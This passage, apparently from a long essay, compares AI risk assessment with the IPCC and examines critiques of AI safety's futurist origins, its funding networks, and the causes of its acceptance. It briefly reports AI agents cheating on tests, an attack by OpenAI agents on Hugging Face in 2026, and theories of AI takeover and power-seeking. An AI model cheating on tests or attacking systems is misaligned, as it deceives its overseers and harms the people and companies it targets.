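RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued that the examples instead show a preference for numbers over qualitative judgement. This explains the 2007 sea-level estimate at least as well as caution does, since the IPCC included what it could calculate and left out what it could not. The cases are also few, and some of the studies behind them used overlapping data. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's 1990 report predicted too much warming. They establish that caution sometimes led the IPCC to understate a danger, but not how often.

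Whichever explanation is right, a panel that publishes only what its members can agree on will tend to neglect unlikely extremes, which can account for most of the risk. Suppose a coastal city would lose $1 billion if the sea rose by 40 centimetres and $50 billion if it rose by two metres. If the smaller rise has a 95% chance and the larger one 5%, the smaller adds $0.95 billion to the expected loss and the larger adds $2.5 billion. A planner who prepared only for the most likely outcome would overlook most of the expected loss.

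Brysse and colleagues mention a 2005 experiment with many versions of a climate model, which gave a nearly 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 8°C. The IPCC did little to explore what that would mean. Its restraint looks better in hindsight, because its 2021 report put the sensitivity very likely between 2 and 5°C. The IPCC became less restrained about sea level. In 2021 it wrote that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, and presented this separately from its main range.

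### The stolen emails and the glacier error

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers released more than a thousand emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. In the most quoted one, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was describing a graph of past temperatures estimated from tree rings and other evidence. Some tree rings had tracked the temperature well until about 1960 and then falsely suggested cooling, so he had replaced the later estimates with thermometer readings. Many readers wrongly thought he had concealed a real fall in temperature.

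Several inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty. The main one, which the university commissioned, still called Jones's graph misleading because he had not explained the substitution clearly. It also criticised the unit for resisting critics' requests for information. The emails gave no reason to doubt that the planet was warming, but they showed scientists treating outside checks as a nuisance, which is damaging for a field that depends on people trusting its procedures.

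The IPCC then had to admit an error of its own. Its authors had written in the 2007 report on impacts that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. They had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly. *Situating the IPCC as a Practice of Writing*, by a researcher who observed the panel's 2010 meeting in South Korea, describes the fierce criticism the panel faced over both the emails and the glaciers. The mistake is a counterexample to "least drama" because the authors exaggerated. Brysse and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from the physical science reports, where authors rely more on models and less on documents from outside the journals.

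The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. In Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) adopted changes to its review process and to the sessions at which governments approve summaries. By June 2012 it had also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and its rules for electing leaders. These reforms made another glacier error less likely. They could do less about the emails, because the Climatic Research Unit belonged to a university and the IPCC did not control how the unit answered its critics.

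### Whether hearing about a consensus changes minds

Studies of the scientific literature find that at least 97% of it supports the conclusion that people are changing the climate. Most people underestimate this figure, so researchers have tested whether telling them the real one changes what they think. In the largest international test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people to one of three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another also read that 88% of scientists agree it is a crisis, a figure from a survey of IPCC authors. The third, a control group, read neither.

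The table gives the effect of the 97% message compared with the control group. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Belief that people cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
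| Worry about it | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

With an effect size of 0.47, the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than roughly 68% of the control group. With an effect size of 0.02, that share is about 51%, which is almost no effect. People learned what scientists think and slightly adjusted their own beliefs, but they did not become noticeably more supportive of public action.

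Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, similarly found modest effects on beliefs and worry, and one found no effect on support for public action. Some studies, mostly American, did find an effect on support. Većkalov and colleagues recruited largely through social media, and two-thirds of their participants had degrees, so the results may not hold for whole populations. Participants also read the message only once, and people might respond differently after years of hearing it.

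The message did not backfire among people on the political right or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates more than others did, because they had started further from the truth.

Adding the 88% figure did not further change beliefs, worry or support. Participants had already guessed about 84%, so they had little to correct. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade, since earlier experiments found that even a little visible disagreement among scientists weakens a consensus message.

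### The American repeal of 2026

American policy shows even more clearly that a government can refuse to act on a scientific finding without challenging it. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the EPA its legal basis for regulating car emissions under the Clean Air Act.

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed to repeal the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, report that the draft relied heavily on a review by five scientists whom the energy secretary had chosen and who doubted mainstream climate science. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, responded with a 135-page report concluding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

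The EPA then said it would not rely on the five scientists' review, but it still repealed the finding on 12 February 2026. The EPA's fact sheet, *Final Rule* (2026), calls the repeal "the single largest deregulatory action in U.S. history". The agency now argued on legal grounds that "air pollution" in the Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that American cars contribute too little to global warming to justify the rules. By the EPA's own figures, the repeal would save $1.3 trillion by 2055 and cost nearly $1.5 trillion, mostly for fuel and maintenance, before counting any damage to the climate or public health.

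The National Academies' report probably changed the government's argument, because environmentalists had warned that the EPA could lose in court if it ignored the scientific evidence, but it did not change the decision. In September the EPA also revoked most of the limits on greenhouse gases from fossil fuel power plants, and environmental and health groups sued (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*). A group of states including Massachusetts and California had already challenged the February repeal, and that case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

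The IPCC was in trouble by then. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that many countries want all three reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028, while India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some later. Supporters of a later date say that timing the reports to fit the review would "politicise" the science. The governments also failed to agree on a budget, so the panel came close to losing its authority to spend money. They settled the 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said the panel could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

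### What AI assessors can borrow

The IPCC's slow timetable suits climate science because the physics does not change while scientists write, but it would not work for AI. The IPCC's current authors started work after their selection in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables, under which the first of the three reports would come out in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 24-fold from August 2025 to April 2028 and more than 100-fold by July 2029.

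Line-by-line approval is the slowest part of the IPCC's process and gives every government a way to obstruct, but it also makes the result harder for governments to disown. Bengio's team does without it, which lets them publish every year but also made it easy for the United States to withhold its support from the 2026 edition. This is probably the right choice, since American delegates approved every line of the IPCC's 2021 summary and their approval did not constrain the EPA five years later.

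Separating confidence from likelihood would suit AI well. Assessors could state with high confidence that current agents sometimes cheat on tests, because several laboratories have measured it. They could also state low confidence in any estimate of the probability of human extinction, and explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree about it.

AI assessors should be more careful about copying the search for consensus. The founders of AI risk research worried mainly about an extreme outcome, which is what a consensus panel is most likely to play down. One remedy is to do what the IPCC did for sea level in 2021, when it described the extreme case separately and said how little it knew about it. An AI panel could also be biased the other way, since people who already expect a catastrophe are more likely to study it. Review editors who do not share that expectation would help guard against this.

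A campaign built on scientific agreement about AI risk would be premature. No survey of AI researchers has found close to 97% agreement on catastrophic risk. If 88% is too low to persuade people about a climate crisis, publicising a smaller majority might mainly draw attention to the disagreement.

Publishing review comments and the replies to them is the easiest IPCC practice for AI assessors to copy and one of the most useful, because it lets outsiders see which warnings the assessors ignored. AI assessors depend on preprints and company reports, much as the IPCC's authors depended on WWF for the claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. At least one reviewer had questioned that date before publication, and the authors left it in.

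## The argument that AI risk research never left its futurist roots

The best-known critics of AI risk research think futurists changed the field's names and won it university posts without giving up its original purpose. These critics are more interested in where the field's ideas came from, who pays for them and whom they benefit than in its findings, whereas climate sceptics mostly dispute what climate scientists have found.

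### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the most influential version of this criticism in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru is known for her research on bias in AI. Torres spent ten years in the movement the paper criticises and co-wrote the history that divides existential risk studies into three waves.

Gebru and Torres asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they studied the writings of leading figures, news investigations into who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the race to build AGI is driven by a bundle of seven ideologies, whose initials spell "TESCREAL": transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective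 altruism and longtermism.

Extropianism was the version of transhumanism that Max More's institute promoted in the 1990s. Modern cosmists, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want to colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings, try to improve their reasoning and decisions. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and uses Bostrom to show how the parts connect. Bostrom was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity and helped to found longtermism. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

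According to Gebru and Torres, the seven ideologies share a history and many members, and their followers expect either paradise or apocalypse and often hold discriminatory attitudes inherited from eugenics. The ideologies also have rich supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres says that AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement", as did the leading AI companies. Torres thinks profit is at most half the reason for the race to AGI. When DeepMind's founders started the company, for example, they already believed that superintelligence would be the turning point of human history, and Google bought it later in the hope of making money.

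Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything is unsafe by design, because nobody can write adequate tests for a product without a defined use. They accuse AI companies of calling themselves safety organisations while selling such products. They would rather engineers built tools for specific purposes, such as diagnosing a disease.

Writing in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label explains something. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares this to American politics, in which Republicans and Democrats disagree about almost everything but both accept democracy.

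Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. An official also cannot infer from the label what its supposed followers want the government to do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Even if that is true, accelerationists want fewer restrictions on AI, while many effective altruists want more. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the most important practical question.

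The critics of AI safety in *First Monday* also had trouble getting published. The editors of the special issue that included Gebru and Torres's paper told Hendrix that they had collected work that was struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors thought earlier reviewers had been unwilling to let people write about power. They may be right, but AI safety researchers give similar reasons for publishing outside the usual journals.

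### Eugenics and Bostrom's email

Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, and its followers tried to control who had children. Followers of the second, which Gebru and Torres date from the 1990s, hoped to improve people within a single generation by means such as genetic engineering. Julian Huxley links the two, since he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after he proposed the word "transhumanism". Transhumanists reply that they want individuals to choose enhancement freely, whereas many eugenicists used force. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice.

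The most damaging evidence of discriminatory attitudes was an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians mailing list in the mid-1990s, which became public in January 2023. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would hear that statement. Bostrom apologised and repudiated the email. He declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying this was outside his expertise. The Center for Genetics and Society, which had criticised his support for genetic enhancement since 2006, concluded that he apparently still held the view. Bostrom says Oxford's investigators found that he did not hold racist views.

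The email supports Gebru and Torres's account of the 1990s, because a founder of the field wrote it to a list at the centre of the movement they describe. It also undid years of careful presentation by FHI, which had long since replaced talk of transforming the human condition with "excellent scholarship". Many people first heard of the Extropians through this email, one of their worst messages. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words. But the email is weak evidence about the thousands of people who took up AI safety later and had never read the list.

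The history of eugenics could bear on the AI argument itself through its view of intelligence. Many eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity that a test could measure, and the idea of an intelligence explosion also seems to need a scale on which machines overtake people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, uses IQ to make this connection. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a machine might improve quickly at some and hardly at all at others, and the explosion could stall. This is a reasonable objection to Good's argument, but people can worry about AI without believing in a single scale. An agent that writes software, finds security flaws and copies itself to other computers could do great harm even if nobody could give it a meaningful IQ.

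*Whose Safety?* also argues that the rules for when AI companies must act are built around future catastrophes and leave out harm to Black people today. The strength of that criticism doesn't depend on whether transhumanists ever wrote about AI.

### The techno-utopian approach

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from inside existential risk studies. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. This approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that our choices should sometimes depend mainly on their effects in the far future.

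Bostrom's definition of existential risk incorporates these values by putting a permanent halt in technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were male.

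They acknowledge that an unpopular value can still be correct, but they worry that a small group with wealthy backers could recommend policies that affect everybody, and that some of these policies might increase the danger. They want researchers to study how a catastrophe could happen separately from what would make it bad, and they want a wider public to help judge the policies.

Cremer and Kemp's own work is evidence against the claim that the field never changed, because they, like many third-wave scholars, study existential risk while rejecting its founders' values. But Cremer and Kemp report that alternative frameworks are much less widely cited, and that none offers a new definition of existential risk. The older values therefore still strongly influenced the best-known books and papers, even though researchers no longer had to share them.

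### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, goes further in *Effective Altruism*, calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She starts with a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots". He thought they would win more support if they called for governments to make new technologies safe and available to all.

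Gleiberman argues that transhumanists then presented their project as a form of humanitarian aid. That year the Singularity Institute asked potential donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Effective altruists later asked much the same question about every charity. Other transhumanists emphasised danger. Gleiberman regards this as a kind of inoculation, in which people admit a project's faults early to protect it from later attacks. In her view, they also began to say "AGI" and "intelligence explosion" to distance themselves from the Singularity.

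The fundraising appeal is good evidence that the style of argument is older than effective altruism. The Trojan horse is harder to accept, because it implies that people concealed their real aim. Bostrom had openly explained how a transhumanist could put safety first. In his 2003 paper he estimated that each second's delay in colonising nearby galaxies costs about 10²⁹ potential lives, which seems to be a reason to hurry. But extinction would lose all of those lives. If colonies could last a billion years, then:

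1% lower risk of extinction = 1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years of delay

By this reasoning, even a utilitarian impatient for the posthuman future should accept a very long delay to slightly improve the odds of reaching it. Transhumanist values can therefore lead to sincere concern for safety, which supports Gleiberman's claim of continuity but weakens her claim of disguise. Inoculation also fails to explain why Yudkowsky now wants to halt the technology he once hoped would bring about the Singularity, since people do not normally oppose what they are trying to publicize.

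Holden Karnofsky is another case that fits the argument poorly. He helped create what became effective altruism's largest fund, but in 2012 he publicly refused to recommend the Singularity Institute. Cremer and Kemp find that his later essays on the "most important century" strongly echo the techno-utopian approach. He seems to have moved towards these ideas over time rather than hiding them from the start.

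### How the community recruits and keeps its members

Shazeda Ahmed noticed members of the AI safety community at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She began studying them as a social group in 2022, when large amounts of new money were entering the field. She wrote *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) with colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. The paper examines how people in the field come to share moral beliefs and ways of deciding what is true.

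Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that the groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community. They examined its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from an effective altruist organisation, take a job at an AI company and keep reading papers on the forums. Forecasts of powerful AI make the work seem urgent, while prizes attract outsiders and show them which problems the community values. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

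Ahmed and her colleagues explain how ideas could outlast the people who first held them, because newcomers learn the same arguments from the same books and advisers. An insider essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, also credits effective altruism and Rationalism with popularising AI safety. But Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine other communities in similar depth, so they could not say whether AI safety is more inward-looking than other young fields. Economists and physicists also train students in shared methods and read one another's drafts.

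People can belong to the community without accepting all its ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix about people who wore effective altruist merchandise and said they liked the community but did not agree with everything in it. Many prominent advocates also came from outside the community, including Russell, Hinton and Bengio, who had long careers in mainstream AI and no record in organised transhumanism.

The evidence of personal ties to futurism is therefore strong for the field's founders and its training programmes. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg all came from the transhumanist movement. The evidence is much weaker for the scientists whom governments now consult.

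### The money and the fall of FTX

Most of the outside money for AI safety still comes from people close to effective altruism. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, which leaves organisations dependent on such donors. Coefficient Giving's funding came to $205 million in about two years, or roughly $100 million a year. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the *First Monday* special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits also spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress.

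People in the same network also have personal ties. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's research centre and has hired staff from AI companies and Coefficient Giving. Christiano later joined the American government's AI institute and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people generally seemed to handle such ties in good faith, but the ties create at least the appearance of conflicts of interest. A donor that funds both researchers and the people who evaluate AI systems can also influence which questions they ask, even if it never requests a particular answer.

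Gebru and Torres put the billionaires' contributions to the TESCREAL bundle at tens of billions of dollars, far more than is known to have gone to safety research. The total is plausible only if it includes investment in building AI. Musk and Andreessen, both on the list of funders, have put far more money into AI companies than into preventing extinction.

The main funders also changed over time. In 2005 the Singularity Institute relied on donors such as Thiel, whereas later funders Moskovitz and Cari Tuna came to the subject through effective altruism. Tallinn is the clearest link between the periods, since he supported the early organisations and still funds the field. A small network has dominated funding for about ten years, which is a good reason for concern about independence, but the evidence does not show that the futurists of 2000 are still paying for the research.

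In 2022 the billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried briefly became another major donor. His FTX Future Fund, named after his cryptocurrency exchange, promised about $160 million in grants within months. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take time off from teaching, and Ahmed says they saw it as a grant like any other. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

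Effective altruism, with its spreadsheets and malaria nets, had given AI risk a more sober image than transhumanism could. After FTX collapsed, effective altruism became an embarrassment too. Reporters looking into Bankman-Fried's beliefs found longtermism, and through it Bostrom's calculations about future people in space. Two months later, a racist email Bostrom had written in 1996 also became public.

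Some people then distanced themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term. Her husband, Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic that year. As with "singularity" in 2013, dropping the word was easier than ending the connections. But Amodei's statement doesn't show that she was hiding a belief in effective altruism, and her marriage to an effective altruist doesn't show that she shares his views.

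Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community dissolved by 2023. By 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever. The fraud showed that effective altruists had trusted a rich donor too readily, but it was not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Whether the argument still depends on futurism

Other critics challenge the idea of superintelligence itself. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025, reposted February 2026) finds science fiction and religious longing throughout speculation about AI. He objects that Bostrom explains how a superintelligent machine might take over the world but not how anyone would build it. He also sees no reason why software would make domination its ultimate purpose. The first objection was fair when Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and it remains a problem for anyone who treats superintelligence as inevitable.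 The second overlooks Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, in which a machine seeks power only as a means to other goals.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes fears of extinction as "wishful worries", imagined threats that distract people from present ones and help a few companies keep control of AI. That description fits executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build AGI. But the paper also counts Hinton, Bostrom and Kurzweil among the "cyberlibertarians" who give such warnings, and Hinton has asked governments to restrict AI, which libertarians would usually oppose.

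A claim can also be true whatever its origin. Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes, and his laws of planetary motion are still right. An idea's origin matters more when people accept the idea on trust, because they need to know whether its supporters had reasons other than the evidence to believe it. Someone who cannot assess the case for AI risk may reasonably give less weight to the views of a person who had hoped for a Singularity since his teens.

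The central fear is older than the organised transhumanist movement. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, published five years before Good's, that warned of a coming "dominance of the machine". Yudkowsky and Bostrom developed these ideas in much more detail. The forecasts are the clearest case of continuity, because Bengio's warnings and the official reports on loss of control still use arguments close to theirs.

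The futurist values are easier to separate from the case for research. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone in the future. People can think that worth preventing without wanting digital minds or space colonies. The far future is decisive only when the probability is tiny. At one in a billion, the expected loss among people now alive is eight deaths, and the risk could be a global priority only if an enormous number of future people were also counted.

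Brennan says that few people have rearranged their lives around odds like that, because those who fear AI generally expect it soon. But Gebru remembers an effective altruist telling her more than ten years ago that even a tiny chance of extinction would make AI the most important problem, because so many people might live in the future. Both could be right, since the people who argued this way when powerful AI seemed distant may no longer need to.

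Longtermists have come to depend on the case for AI risk. Many consider AI the leading threat to humanity's survival this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) therefore treats doubts about that threat as doubts about longtermism too. If the case for AI risk fails, spending on poverty and global health looks better by comparison.

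## Whether distance from futurism caused academic and policy acceptance

Gleiberman's description of effective altruism as a Trojan horse implies that people accepted AI risk research because it no longer looked futurist. Many people in the field have similarly thought that its new names and vocabulary helped it gain acceptance. Acceptance did follow those changes, but it also followed rapid progress in AI, warnings from eminent scientists, large donations and, in 2026, an attack by AI agents on a real company. Any of these might explain it better.

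### What each explanation predicts

If the field gained acceptance mainly by distancing itself from futurism, people whom futurism had put off should have changed their minds fairly soon after the field changed its names and restated its problems. It mostly did this between 2013 and 2016. Researchers who later went back to blunt talk of extinction should also have lost their audience.

If progress in AI was the main cause, AI scientists should have changed their minds after visible advances and mentioned those advances when explaining why. Who gave the warnings should have mattered little. If the main cause was eminent supporters, they should have persuaded people who could not judge the arguments themselves, such as students and officials, mostly after the 2015 open letter and the 2023 warnings. If it was money, the field should have gained more newcomers than converted sceptics, and grown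 most in work that donors paid for. If it was incidents, officials and security specialists should have changed their minds, and only recently.

Two counts of conference papers help with the timing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three big machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. *Whose Safety?* includes a similar count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Both define safety narrowly and leave out ordinary work on reliability. Both also used closely related models that read only titles and abstracts, so the counts may share some errors. In the table, the 2019 figure comes from the three conferences and the later ones from the ten.

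| Date | Event | Explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | Distancing | Little visible academic interest at first |
| About 2014 | Machines begin to recognise images and speech | AI progress | Selman reports a change of opinion among AI researchers |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico letter and Musk's grants | Eminent supporters, money | 37 teams receive grants |
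| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Distancing | Safety is still only 0.3% of papers in 2019 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and FTX collapses | AI progress, loss of money | Safety rises from 1.5% of papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 |
| May 2023 | Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe | Eminent supporters | Bletchley summit that November |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Incidents | UN panel's brief on loss of control in September |

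These dates count against distancing as the main cause. Six years after MIRI took its new name, and three years after *Concrete Problems*, the three conferences accepted nine safety papers between them. Some delay is natural because new researchers take years to train. But the jump came in 2024, soon after the field had become blunter in public with its May 2023 statement on extinction. Growth from a very low base had begun earlier. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh date that growth to 2016 and assume, without testing it, that deep learning was part of the cause.

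The effects of ChatGPT and of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings can't be separated by date, because the warnings came within six months of ChatGPT's release. The dates give less support to the funding explanation, because FTX's collapse removed a major donor just before acceptance grew fastest.

In the analysis of three conferences, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list. In 2026, before the year's last conference, 150 of the 954 papers they could examine had one. Papers without a link therefore account for 800 of the 945 additional papers, or about 85%. The analysts think they missed about a tenth of the links, which would not change that share much. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of the total and far more than any other charitable funder.

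Donors could still have mattered indirectly, by paying for the early posts and research agendas that outsiders later built on. Sandberg describes FHI's method as finding a neglected subject, showing that researchers can make progress on it, and handing it on once others take it up. We would expect the field to grow outside its founding network if this method worked, but also if companies and computer scientists had taken up the subject for their own reasons.

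### Why Bart Selman thought opinion had changed

In 2009, Selman co-chaired the AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion. About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

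His main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. AI researchers had spent decades developing methods for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that the machine would have a description of its surroundings. Nothing could provide one reliably, so the methods were of limited use to a robot. Once a machine could recognise what it saw and heard, it could apply all of them to the real world.

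Selman also mentioned deep learning. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed far more data and computing power. Nobody had predicted its success, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. He added that companies were now investing on a scale new to the field. He did not mention new names, Oxford posts or famous supporters.

Even his vocabulary fits the progress explanation. He put "intelligence explosion" in his title and recommended "Friendly AI by design", an idea he credited to Russell. The field was then abandoning both phrases as embarrassing. If better terminology had persuaded him, he probably would not have kept using the old terms.

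His remark that the warnings came from outside AI partly supports the other side, since it suggests that their source affected how seriously the panel took them. The slides are also one scientist's account. He doesn't give figures for how many colleagues had changed their minds, and scientists may prefer to credit evidence even when a respected colleague persuaded them.

Agreement about progress in AI did not lead to agreement about what to do. Selman pointed out that the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had faced immediate risks, which they could reduce by containing their experiments. General techniques such as face recognition would be much harder to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as limits that engineers could prove a system would obey, or a separate AI that monitored it.

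### ChatGPT and the agent incidents of 2026

ChatGPT let officials see for themselves what Selman had seen in the laboratory. Britain had a taskforce on advanced AI within months of ChatGPT's release, and governments met at Bletchley Park within a year. In this period, the subject gained acceptance faster among policymakers than among academics. Only 1.5% of papers at the ten conferences concerned safety in 2023, and Price notes that people were discussing existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street while *Nature*'s editors were urging everyone to stop talking about it.

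Ministers needed more than a capable chatbot to start thinking about human extinction, since it might equally have led them to think about unemployment or cheating at school. Someone had to have the argument about loss of control ready, and the people who did had mostly learned it from FHI, MIRI and their associates. This is good evidence that the earlier work mattered, but weaker evidence that distancing from futurism did, because officials who had used ChatGPT might have listened to the same argument under its old name.

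Progress in AI does not fully explain acceptance either. In 2025 models improved and the share of safety papers rose again, to 6.4%, but the American government removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The change of president explains the new name better than any development in AI research does.

Officials responded quickly to the incidents of 2026. The UN's scientific panel published its brief two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and by December the European Commission was reportedly planning investigations. Security specialists also cited the incidents when they called for tighter oversight. The incident explanation predicts responses from these groups at roughly these times.

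However, the UN had set up its panel in 2025, and the Commission's powers come from a law the EU passed before the attack. The incidents gave existing bodies something to act on, but cannot explain why governments had created those bodies.

Ordinary people also seem to respond more to events than to forecasts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots, a harm unrelated to superintelligence.

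### What the academic figures measure

By 2025, safety papers outnumbered AI ethics papers at the ten conferences, 1,282 to 1,213. Students also want to work on safety, and Naomi Saphra told Transformer that it had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science.

Citation counts suggest the same. According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, scientists published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 through 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

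This is weaker evidence of acceptance than it appears. ETO used a very broad definition that includes security and related concerns, and the model that sorted the articles misclassified some. A few famous papers can also raise an average a lot. Most importantly, ETO did not report who was citing whom, so we can't tell how many citations came from outside the founding community.

Growth by country is better evidence about the cause. ETO's *AI safety* reports that between 2019 and 2024 the yearly number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 139% in Germany, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. The movement that embarrassed the field was largely American and British. If its bad reputation had been the main obstacle, research should have grown fastest where people knew of it, but it grew faster in countries where few researchers can have had an opinion of the Singularity Institute.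 Part of the difference comes from low starting points and from the overall growth of AI research in China and India.

The papers' subjects are the best evidence that restating the problems helped. *Whose Safety?* covers 2,182 safety papers, nearly three-quarters of which deal with interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), attacks that test a model's safeguards, or training a model to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or ways to control an uncooperative AI. In the count that runs into 2026, those four subjects make up 101 of 2,328 papers, or about 4%.

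Machine learning researchers therefore took up safety mostly in the technical form that *Concrete Problems* and similar agendas had given it. That form may have been necessary for the growth after 2022, though it produced little growth on its own. But companies selling chatbots needed this kind of work anyway. The figures also don't show that researchers accepted the case for catastrophic risk, because a reviewer can approve a paper on interpretability without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

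### The divide between safety and ethics researchers

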